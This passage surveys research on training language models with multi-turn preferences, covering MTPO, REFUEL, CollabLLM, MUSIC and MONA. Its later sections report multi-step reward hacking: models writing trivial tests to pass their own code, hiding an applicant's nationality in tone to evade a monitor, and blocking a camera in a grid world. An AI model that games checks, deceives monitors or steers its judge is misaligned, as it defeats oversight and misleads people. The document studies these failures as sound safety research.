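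Extra turns also lengthen the text the agent must read. To separate the effect of more turns from that of longer text, the researchers could adjust the length of the room descriptions so that attempts with 20 and 80 actions contain the same number of tokens. In the main experiment, the replies to the agent's actions should be predictable, because random replies would add the remainder that multi-turn DPO ignores.

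All methods should start from the same model, which should succeed about equally often at every length. The useful comparisons are:

- DPO on complete attempts, from a fixed dataset
- the same loss on fresh attempts after each round
- DPO on single decisions, labelled by rollouts
- standard GRPO
- GRPO with credit for individual actions
- fine-tuning on successful attempts only

Each method should get the same number of environment actions, including those spent on rollouts, and the same number of trial settings at each length. If two methods have success rates near 50% and differ by 5 points, the test would need about 1,600 tasks per method for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Each method would also need several training runs, because this figure accounts only for randomness in the test.

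If coarse credit makes long tasks hard for DPO, the benefit of labelling single decisions should grow with task length. If the fixed dataset is the cause, the benefit of fresh attempts should grow instead. If all six methods do about as well with 80 actions as with 10, the poor results on longer tasks in earlier studies probably came from the difficulty of those tasks or the length of the text. Moving the three decisions from the start of the task to the end would then test whether a short horizon is a problem, since labels based on only the next few actions should work for late decisions but fail for early ones.

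## Preferences over whole conversations

The first reply in a conversation often determines how well the rest of it goes, but no one can see its effects until later. Suppose a woman asks a model to write a speech for her sister's wedding. The model can write one immediately, guessing the length, tone and stories, or it can first ask how long she has to speak and what she wants to mention. A rater who compares only these two replies will probably prefer a polished four-minute speech to two questions.

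Suppose the model writes the speech. The woman replies that she has two minutes and doesn't want jokes about old boyfriends. The model shortens its draft but keeps a childhood story that it made up. She points this out, and the model replaces the story with another invented one. After three replies she still has a speech she can't give. If the model had asked for details first, her second message would have contained the time limit and a true story. The second reply would have been a usable draft, and the third a final version.

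A label on the first reply alone has a short horizon in the strict sense, and it can change the model's behaviour drastically. If raters prefer the immediate speech to a question 80% of the time, and DPO fits that frequency exactly with $\beta=0.1$, a model that used to ask a question half the time will ask one in about one in a million conversations.

Whether asking is better depends on how likely the guess is to suit the user. The table assumes that a suitable guess always succeeds, an unsuitable guess succeeds after corrections half the time, and asking first succeeds 90% of the time. The last column is for raters who see both finished conversations and choose at random if both succeed or both fail.

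| Chance that the guess suits the user | Success after guessing | Success after asking | Raters who prefer the conversation with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 58% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 98% | 90% | 46% |

These raters favour the question only where it helps. Their preferences split closer to 50/50 than those of raters who see one reply, because either conversation can go well or badly for other reasons. A developer therefore needs more labels to learn from them.

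*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of case to argue for comparing whole conversations. It also mentions a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake on its own but may be part of a good strategy.

Some evidence suggests that a model's early guesses cause errors later in a conversation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, split problems into parts and gave them to models over several turns. GPT-4o, used to classify the causes of wrong final answers, attributed 70 to 90% of them to the model's earlier replies. But the study included only problems that the model usually solved when it had all the information at once. This leaves out many failures of plain reasoning, so the share among all errors is probably lower.

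### Comparing complete conversations

Lang and colleagues' method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), has a model hold two conversations from the same starting point. A preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs, estimates the probability that one conversation is better than the other. A value network then estimates how much each reply contributed. MTPO is online reinforcement learning and has more components than DPO, but it only needs labels comparing finished conversations.

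They tested it on simulated lessons, in which one small language model taught a topic to another. The teacher had to find out how the student preferred to learn, for example through discussions or practical exercises. Gemini Ultra judged which of two lessons was better. The main baseline was the two-stage method with labels on single replies. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's lessons to the second's, across 1,000 conversations. The MTPO results are for the better of its two versions.

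| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method on conversations, against the same on single replies | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO, against the two-stage method on single replies | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO, against the two-stage method on conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences for training, so these figures measure how well each method learned to match that judge's preferences. Lang and colleagues say this was their aim, and that they were not trying to match human raters' preferences.

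Another baseline compared two replies to the same message rather than complete conversations. It continued the conversation from each reply and labelled the replies by how the continuations compared. With a different model as the judge, this method did no better than labelling the replies directly, which won 51.5% of comparisons. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date as the model changes, because they are based on how the old model would have continued.

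MTPO also drops the Bradley–Terry model, so it can handle cyclic preferences. Suppose raters prefer a thorough lesson to a lively one 80% of the time, a lively lesson to a short one 60% of the time, and a short lesson to a thorough one 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives the thorough lesson the highest score, even though raters usually prefer the short lesson to it.

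MTPO instead looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium in this example gives short lessons 60% of the time and each of the other two kinds 20% of the time. MTPO's lead over the two-stage method is consistent with such cycles, but it could also be because MTPO kept comparing fresh conversations from the current model, while the two-stage method's reward model was fixed.

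Learning from comparisons worked almost as well as learning from a true score where one existed. In a simulated car dealership, training directly on sale prices gave an average score of 58.4, while MTPO reached 57.1 using only comparisons based on those prices.

### Comparing replies by how the conversation ends

A developer can also compare two single replies but base the label on how the conversation continues after each one. REFUEL, introduced by Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) in *Regressing the Relative Future*, has the current model talk to a simulated user. It then returns to a random turn, samples a second reply, and continues the conversation from there to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

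Let $y$ and $y'$ be the two replies, $s$ the conversation before them, $\pi_t$ the current model, and $R$ and $R'$ the final scores. REFUEL minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ controls how far each round moves the model. The bracket is the same difference of log-ratios as in DPO, but REFUEL fits it to the size of the difference in score instead of to a label. A squared error is smallest at the average, so a user's unpredictable replies average out. In the earlier example of the risky action, this loss would learn the correct gap of +2.

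REFUEL addresses a second problem. People usually apply DPO to conversations by treating everything before the last reply as a long prompt. Another model often wrote the earlier replies in that prompt, so training doesn't prepare a model for conversations that contain its own mistakes.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. The table separates the effects of the two changes, and all the trained models used the same kind of squared-error loss. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the original model, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over five turns.

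| | Histories from the dataset | Histories from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the last reply only | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Training on any reply, scored by how the conversation ends | 54.2 | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

Looking ahead and using the model's own histories helped by similar amounts, and the gains were roughly additive. With DPO's loss, looking ahead alone raised the figure from 51.6 to 52.7, and using the model's own histories alone raised it to 53.7. Gao and colleagues did not report DPO with both changes. The test used 500 conversations, so a win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about 2 points, and differences of this size are suggestive at best.

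REFUEL's advantage appeared late in the conversations. On the first reply, its win rate was 55.2%, lower than three of the four DPO variants. On the fifth, it was 58.6%, while no DPO variant exceeded 52.4%. REFUEL also overtook Llama 3.1 70B on the fourth and fifth replies, although the larger model had the higher average win rate.

The two changes may not be separable on other data. When the user's questions came from a fixed list, looking ahead from the dataset's histories won only 34.4% of comparisons, while training on the last reply alone won 70.4% and REFUEL won 79.6%.

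### Rewarding replies that help later

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) apply DPO directly to replies scored by simulating how the conversation continues. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal, such as a particular article to write, and each candidate reply is followed by a few more simulated turns. The score combines success at the task with another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text. A reply's reward is its average score across continuations, and replies with higher and lower rewards form preference pairs.

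They trained Llama 3.1 8B on editing documents, writing code and solving difficult mathematics problems. The document score measures overlap with the target article, and the last column shows a model's rating, out of 100, of interactivity on the document task.

| Model | Documents | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
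| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 |

The paper's headline result is an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance for online DPO over the best baseline. The absolute gains over the prompted model are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward included a rating of interactivity. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, which shows why a fixed instruction to ask is a poor substitute for learning when to ask.

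In a more direct comparison on document editing, rewards based on one to three future turns also did better than rewards based on the immediate reply, and looking further ahead generally helped more.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. This is the most persuasive result because the users were not simulated.

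Asking questions can't solve every problem with early replies. Chen and colleagues point out that users sometimes give wrong information and correct it later, and a model with no reason to doubt the information won't know to ask about it. They instead train the model to recover after the correction. The training checks the final answer and also rewards the model if that answer would have been likely had it received all the correct information at once. They report that this beat ordinary fine-tuning and did at least about as well as training the model to hold back when information was missing.

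### Reward models and critics for conversations

REFUEL relies on a reward model that can score a whole conversation, but the usual preference data are poorly suited to training one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MUSIC* that most public preference pairs are either single replies or conversations that differ only in the last turn. People need much more time to compare two long conversations that differ throughout.

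Their method generates such pairs automatically. Gemini 1.5 Pro continues two conversations from a shared opening, playing both user and assistant. In one, the assistant secretly answers a slightly different request at every turn, which makes it the rejected conversation. Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 existing ones and trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B.

With the added pairs, the reward model's accuracy on single replies rose from 85.7% to 87.2% on the benchmark RewardBench. When it chose the best of several replies at each of three turns, the resulting conversations were judged better than those chosen by a model trained without the added pairs. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro both judged the conversations and wrote the training pairs. Answering the wrong request is also a fairly obvious fault, and a reward model that learns to detect it may still not recognise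 that a clarifying question was better than a plausible guess.

SWEET-RL, a 2025 method for collaborative tasks, assigns credit to individual turns. According to *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), it trains a critic that has extra information during training and uses that critic to reward each step. In the wedding example, a critic given the two-minute limit could mark the first draft as too long before the woman said so. The critic isn't needed after training, so the finished model doesn't depend on hidden information.

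Xu and colleagues propose a customer service system in which one model plans and another writes the messages. They describe its reward as based on business results, but their formulas reward the planner for matching a teacher model's plan and the writer for its scores from GPT-4. The researchers devised their own measure of engagement, on which the system beat PPO by 7.7% on one shopping dataset but by only 0.6% on MultiWOZ, a public benchmark. The study is therefore weak evidence for rewarding conversations by their commercial outcome.

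### What a simulated user may get wrong

Most of these experiments train a model with a simulated user and then test it with a similar one. The model may learn habits that suit the simulator but annoy people.

Patience is a likely example. A simulator answers every question, but some real users will leave. In the wedding example, asking is better than guessing if the guess has less than an 80% chance of being suitable. If a fifth of users leave when they get a question instead of a speech, asking succeeds only 72% of the time, and the threshold falls to 44%. A model trained with a perfectly patient simulator would ask far too often.

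Simulated users may also describe their needs more clearly than people do, or accept a poor answer too easily. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulators and model judges can have their own biases. The results of CollabLLM's study with real users are reassuring for document writing, but a tired customer who wants a refund may react differently from a paid participant.

### When looking ahead teaches a model to steer its judge

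A tutoring model rewarded when a student rates the whole lesson highly could learn to set easy exercises at the start, so that the student gets everything right and feels successful. No single message would look wrong, and the student's rating would be sincere. A model trained only on the immediate quality of each message would have no incentive to influence the final rating this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this kind of behaviour multi-step reward hacking. A model carries out a plan that earns a high reward but that its developers would not want, and at least two of the steps are necessary for the plan to work. Their remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for the sum of present and future rewards. MONA chooses it for

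$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned a reward for being correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests it had not seen. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code did not influence how the model learned to write the tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

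The second experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

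The monitor contributed less to this result than it seems. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded the information in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Both experiments had only two steps, so the researchers used a grid world to vary the horizon. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but in some settings it still performed well without blocking the camera.

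### Two meanings of myopic training

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic optimisation, distinguishes two possible meanings of "myopic training". In the first, the training algorithm does not pass credit back from later rewards to earlier actions, so each action is trained only on its own score. In the second, an action's score does not depend on what actually happened afterwards.

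CollabLLM is myopic in only the first sense, whereas MONA requires both. Its DPO loss compares two replies and ignores everything after them, but the labels depend on scores from simulated continuations. This scoring credits each reply for what happens later, so the model still has an incentive to set up high scores later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without the second one. In the loan task, they kept the myopic optimisation but based approval on the outcome when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The hidden signals returned because the tone of the summary influenced the frozen copy too. CollabLLM and REFUEL score replies similarly, although nobody in these studies tested either method for such manipulation.

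Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how safe they are. They put an overseer's own predictions near the top, and letting the model finish the task in a simulator second to last, just above ordinary reinforcement learning. The simulator method's remaining advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is that the model can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. A crude simulated user therefore hurts performance but slightly reduces the risk that the model learns to manipulate real people.

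Ngo's main objection is that approval and reward are interchangeable in principle. For any approval function $M$, the reward

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

makes the same actions optimal over the long run as $M$ does in a single step. Suppose an overseer gives the wedding question an approval of 0.9, and the best final reply after it also gets 0.9. With $\gamma=1$, the equivalent rewards are 0 for the question and 0.9 for the reply. Myopic optimisation alone therefore doesn't make a model's incentives safer. If it helps, the benefit has to come from how the overseer arrives at the approvals.

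Ngo doubts that this benefit persists in a capable system. To judge the first paragraph of a novel, an overseer may have to predict the rest of it, and propaganda in the predicted text could sway the overseer just as the real text would. Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than carrying it out, so an overseer can often see that an action is useful without predicting every later one. Defenders of approval add that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward, because wrongly approving one odd action does not give the model a reason to pursue a harmful goal through many others. That is plausible when the overseer judges each action separately, but less so when the same misconception affects all the judgements.

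### What a short horizon costs

MONA limits a model to strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, a top Go player. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so a model trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

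The simulated lessons in Lang and colleagues' study give a rough idea of how much performance MONA's approach might lose in conversation. The study's judge of single replies was told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, much as an overseer makes forecasts in MONA. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with MTPO won 95.1% of comparisons with the model trained on those forecasts. But the judge of the finished lessons was the same one that training had optimised for, so the experiment can't separate better teaching from better ways of pleasing that judge, which is the distinction that matters for MONA.

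Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct. They also list problems MONA can't solve, such as flattery. A flattering reply can earn a high reward immediately, so myopic optimisation doesn't discourage it. Other researchers have proposed reducing flattery by showing raters the simulated consequences of a reply before they judge it, but this makes the rating depend on outcomes again and could bring back multi-step manipulation.

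### How far to look, and who should judge

CollabLLM looked up to three turns ahead, and REFUEL's conversations had at most five turns. Neither shows what would happen over fifty turns, or with a label that depended on whether the user was still satisfied a week later. The right horizon probably depends on how easily the model can influence the final judgement. If a program checks the result and the model can't affect that program, looking all the way to the end is fairly safe. The tests in the MONA experiment didn't meet this condition, because the model wrote them itself.

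Users know best whether they got what they wanted, but the model has been influencing them throughout the conversation. An outside rater is less involved but may not know the user's goal. A language model can judge thousands of long conversations at low cost, but if it also plays the user, any blind spot it has will affect both the training and the test.

A useful experiment would train copies of the same model on labels based on the next one, three, ten or thirty turns, then evaluate each copy with people and checks that played no part in training. If the training score keeps rising with the number of turns while the independent scores level off or fall, the model has started to learn what the training judge rewards rather than how to converse better.
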